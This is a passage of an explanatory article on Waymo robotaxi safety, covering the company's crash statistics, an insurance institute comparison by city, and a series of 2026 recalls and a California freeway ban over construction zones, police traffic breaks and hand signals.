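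The cars therefore plan, but they do not rely on software alone. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, calls them "highly automated" rather than autonomous because of the people behind the scenes. Waymo's safety record covers the whole service, so it does not show how much each part contributes.

### 271 million miles

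By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles (436 million km) with nobody at the wheel. The company reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* also gives reductions of 93% for crashes with pedestrians and 86% for crashes with cyclists.

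The benchmark is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance:

expected crashes = Σ_k m_k h_k,

where m_k is the number of miles the taxis drove in area k and h_k is the human crash rate per mile there. Waymo derives the human rates from police crash records and traffic estimates for the places where it operates. It puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. If that is 82% of the expected number, people would have had about 1,026 such crashes and the taxis had about 185. The rates would be 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

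The choice of areas matters because taxis spend much of their time on busy streets. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. For a fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre, the human benchmark should be 5.2. If only 30% of ordinary traffic is in the centre, the citywide average is 3.2. A fleet with 2.6 injury crashes per million miles would then look 50% safer than human drivers when compared with the benchmark of 5.2, but only 19% safer when compared with the citywide average.

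About 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach police records, while Waymo has to report even minor crashes. CarScoops infers that the taxis are probably even safer than the figures suggest. That follows only if the benchmark leaves out unreported crashes, in which case including them would raise the reduction from 82% to 88%. If the benchmark already includes them, using police reports alone would lower the reduction to 74%, which is still a large advantage for the taxis.

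Some of driverless taxis' advantage over human drivers probably comes from never being drunk, tired or distracted. The human average includes drivers who are, so a driverless taxi can do better than that average without handling unfamiliar situations better than an alert, sober person.

In one of Waymo's videos, which resembles the example of the child behind the van, a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car and the taxi stops before hitting him. The clip does not show whether the taxi had slowed down as a precaution or reacted quickly, and Waymo chose which clips to release. In January, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations.

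Reimer's main caution about the record is that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a low death rate would take 275 million miles, close to the distance Waymo has driven, but they assumed no deaths and a car that stayed the same. Waymo gave its freeway-capable cars new software between June 16 and June 29, so its cars drove almost none of their 271 million miles with that version.

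A good average can also hide a problem on one type of road. Waymo only began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Suppose 3% of its total mileage was on freeways and injury crashes were as frequent per mile there as elsewhere. If the freeway rate then doubled, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 81%.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in July 2026. It covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes.

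| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The institute began with 736 reported crashes. It judged that 22% of these were serious enough for police to record, and that the car was driving itself in 64. If the 68% reduction is based on those 64 crashes, the human rate would have produced about 200. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction is probably between 59% and 75%, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

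Austin's figure is much less certain because the sample was small. If a city's human crash rate predicts four crashes and the taxis have four, the 95% confidence interval for the taxis' true rate runs from 73% below the human rate to about two and a half times the human rate. The Austin result is therefore weak evidence that the taxis were worse there, and it does not show that they were as good as elsewhere.

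The study, in which an outside group did the counting, supports Waymo's own figures. But it covers only the period before the company's California freeway service began, and its lead author, Eric Teoh, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

The data are even less suitable for comparing operators. A fair comparison needs the number of miles each company's cars drove without human supervision, where they drove, and crash counts that use the same definition. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the car to monitor the driving. A crash rate from those trips reflects both the software and the employee, so comparing it with Waymo's driverless rate would be misleading.

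### Through the cones

Waymo's most serious problems in 2026 involved freeway lanes closed for construction. The company described the first cases to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls. For Waymo, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's safety committee reviewed six cases in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on April 11 and five on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

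These thirteen entries happened on only three days. When one person misreads a closure, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Sharing information could turn this into an advantage, because once one car reports a closure, the rest of the fleet can avoid it.

Waymo gave two causes. Some cars failed to recognize the construction zone, and some were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A simple model shows how either could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a car thinks a lane is closed with probability p, assigns a cost C to entering a closed lane, and assigns a cost H to staying close to another hazard. It enters the lane if

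pC < H.

Let H be 10, and suppose a car enters a street if the chance of a closure multiplied by the penalty for entering a closed street is less than H. A car that sets a suitably high penalty of 100 but estimates only a 5% chance of a closure enters, because 5 is less than 10. A car that estimates a 90% chance but sets a penalty of only 10 also enters, because 9 is less than 10. Better recognition would correct the first car but not the second, because the second car's penalty is too low.

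Waymo addressed both causes. It updated its software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved its advance information about planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25 and gradually restored freeway rides for passengers from late July.

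The problem returned between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6 it updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

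Waymo listed thirteen entries over 38 days in the spring and eleven over 40 days in the autumn, after its remedy. The remedy did not eliminate the problem, but it may have made the cars less likely to enter each closure they met. The counts can't be used to check this because they leave out the closures the cars handled correctly.

### The police traffic break and the freeway ban

In another incident, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. A Waymo tried to overtake the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

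Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, and the first one confused him. He stayed behind the patrol car anyway, because an officer swerving across the road with lights on obviously did not want anyone to pass. A driver can work this out without knowing the manoeuvre's name or a specific rule for it. A planner that treated the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle would try to pass it.

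On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". It pointed to the traffic break and to three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

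Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere it had offered them, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The taxis still ran on other streets, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. To address the first, Waymo temporarily kept the cars off freeways, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

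The ban and the crash record are consistent because they are based on different events. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so these do not add to its crash count, but they are still evidence of danger to the people working behind the cones. If the eleven autumn entries were independent trials, seeing no collisions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 24% per entry. They were probably not independent, which makes the absence of collisions even less reassuring.

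### Stopping and staying stopped

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Because of the fault, a car could stop for a hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, before it filed the recall.

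As with the child who disappears behind the van, the driver should remember the officer while she is hidden, but for longer. Suppose officers direct traffic at a junction for ten minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. If a passing truck hides one for five seconds, the probability that she is still directing traffic is e^(−5/600), or about 99%. The corresponding probability for the child after five seconds is 23%.

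A car could set off too early because it had forgotten the officer. It could also remember her but wrongly conclude that her instruction had expired, or give a green light priority over it. The collision therefore does not prove that the car lacked memory. The car needed both to remember the instruction and to have a rule for how long it remained in force.

Waymo had a similar problem earlier with school buses. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* described cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights but then set off before the lights went out. Its description of the defect also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that these features may have interfered with the rule for school buses.

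In November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles into whether Waymo's software update had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars were recalled in May because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable. The table compares the five recalls.

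| Recall | What the car had noticed | What it might then do |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | The stopped bus | Set off too early |
| Floods, May 2026 | Possibly impassable water | Slow down but keep going |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Not always the zone | Drive in at speed |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | Not always the closure | Enter and keep driving |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | The signal to stop | Set off without permission |

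In three of the five faults, the car had already detected what mattered and begun to respond, but it chose the wrong strength or duration for that response. Better sensors alone would therefore not have fixed all five.

### When the rules of a place change

In most of these failures, cones, a patrol car, an officer or a school bus had temporarily replaced the normal rules for a stretch of road. A lane that was open the day before might be closed, or a green light might no longer mean go. An agent playing Doom never has to cope with such changes, because the rules stay the same throughout a match.

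Waymo's cars plan, so the failures show that planning is not sufficient, but they are not evidence against reactive policies. If a planner's map and sensors wrongly indicate that a lane is open, the planner can compare many paths and still choose one that runs through traffic cones.

Waymo's good crash record also does not show that planning is necessary. Its cars differ from a policy like Gigaflow's in many other ways, including their sensors, training and human support. To measure how much planning contributes, Waymo would have to compare otherwise identical cars with and without it, as the DriveRL researchers did in simulation. A company could reasonably refuse to run that test on public roads.

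Hogan argues that driving is a social behaviour as well as a matter of rules, and expects companies to solve its endless special cases one at a time, "recall by recall". The construction-zone and school-bus cases suggest that this will be slow, because in both, cars kept making similar mistakes after an update meant to stop them. Human drivers also make such mistakes, and the available figures don't include how often people enter closed lanes or pass a stopped school bus in the same places. But a person who has learned what cones mean in one city can usually apply that knowledge in another.

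Remote staff can supply some of the missing judgement, but only if the software or a person monitoring the car detects a problem. When the software cannot determine whether a row of cones closes a lane, the car can stop and request help. The cars in Phoenix did not recognize the closure signs, so nothing triggered a request.
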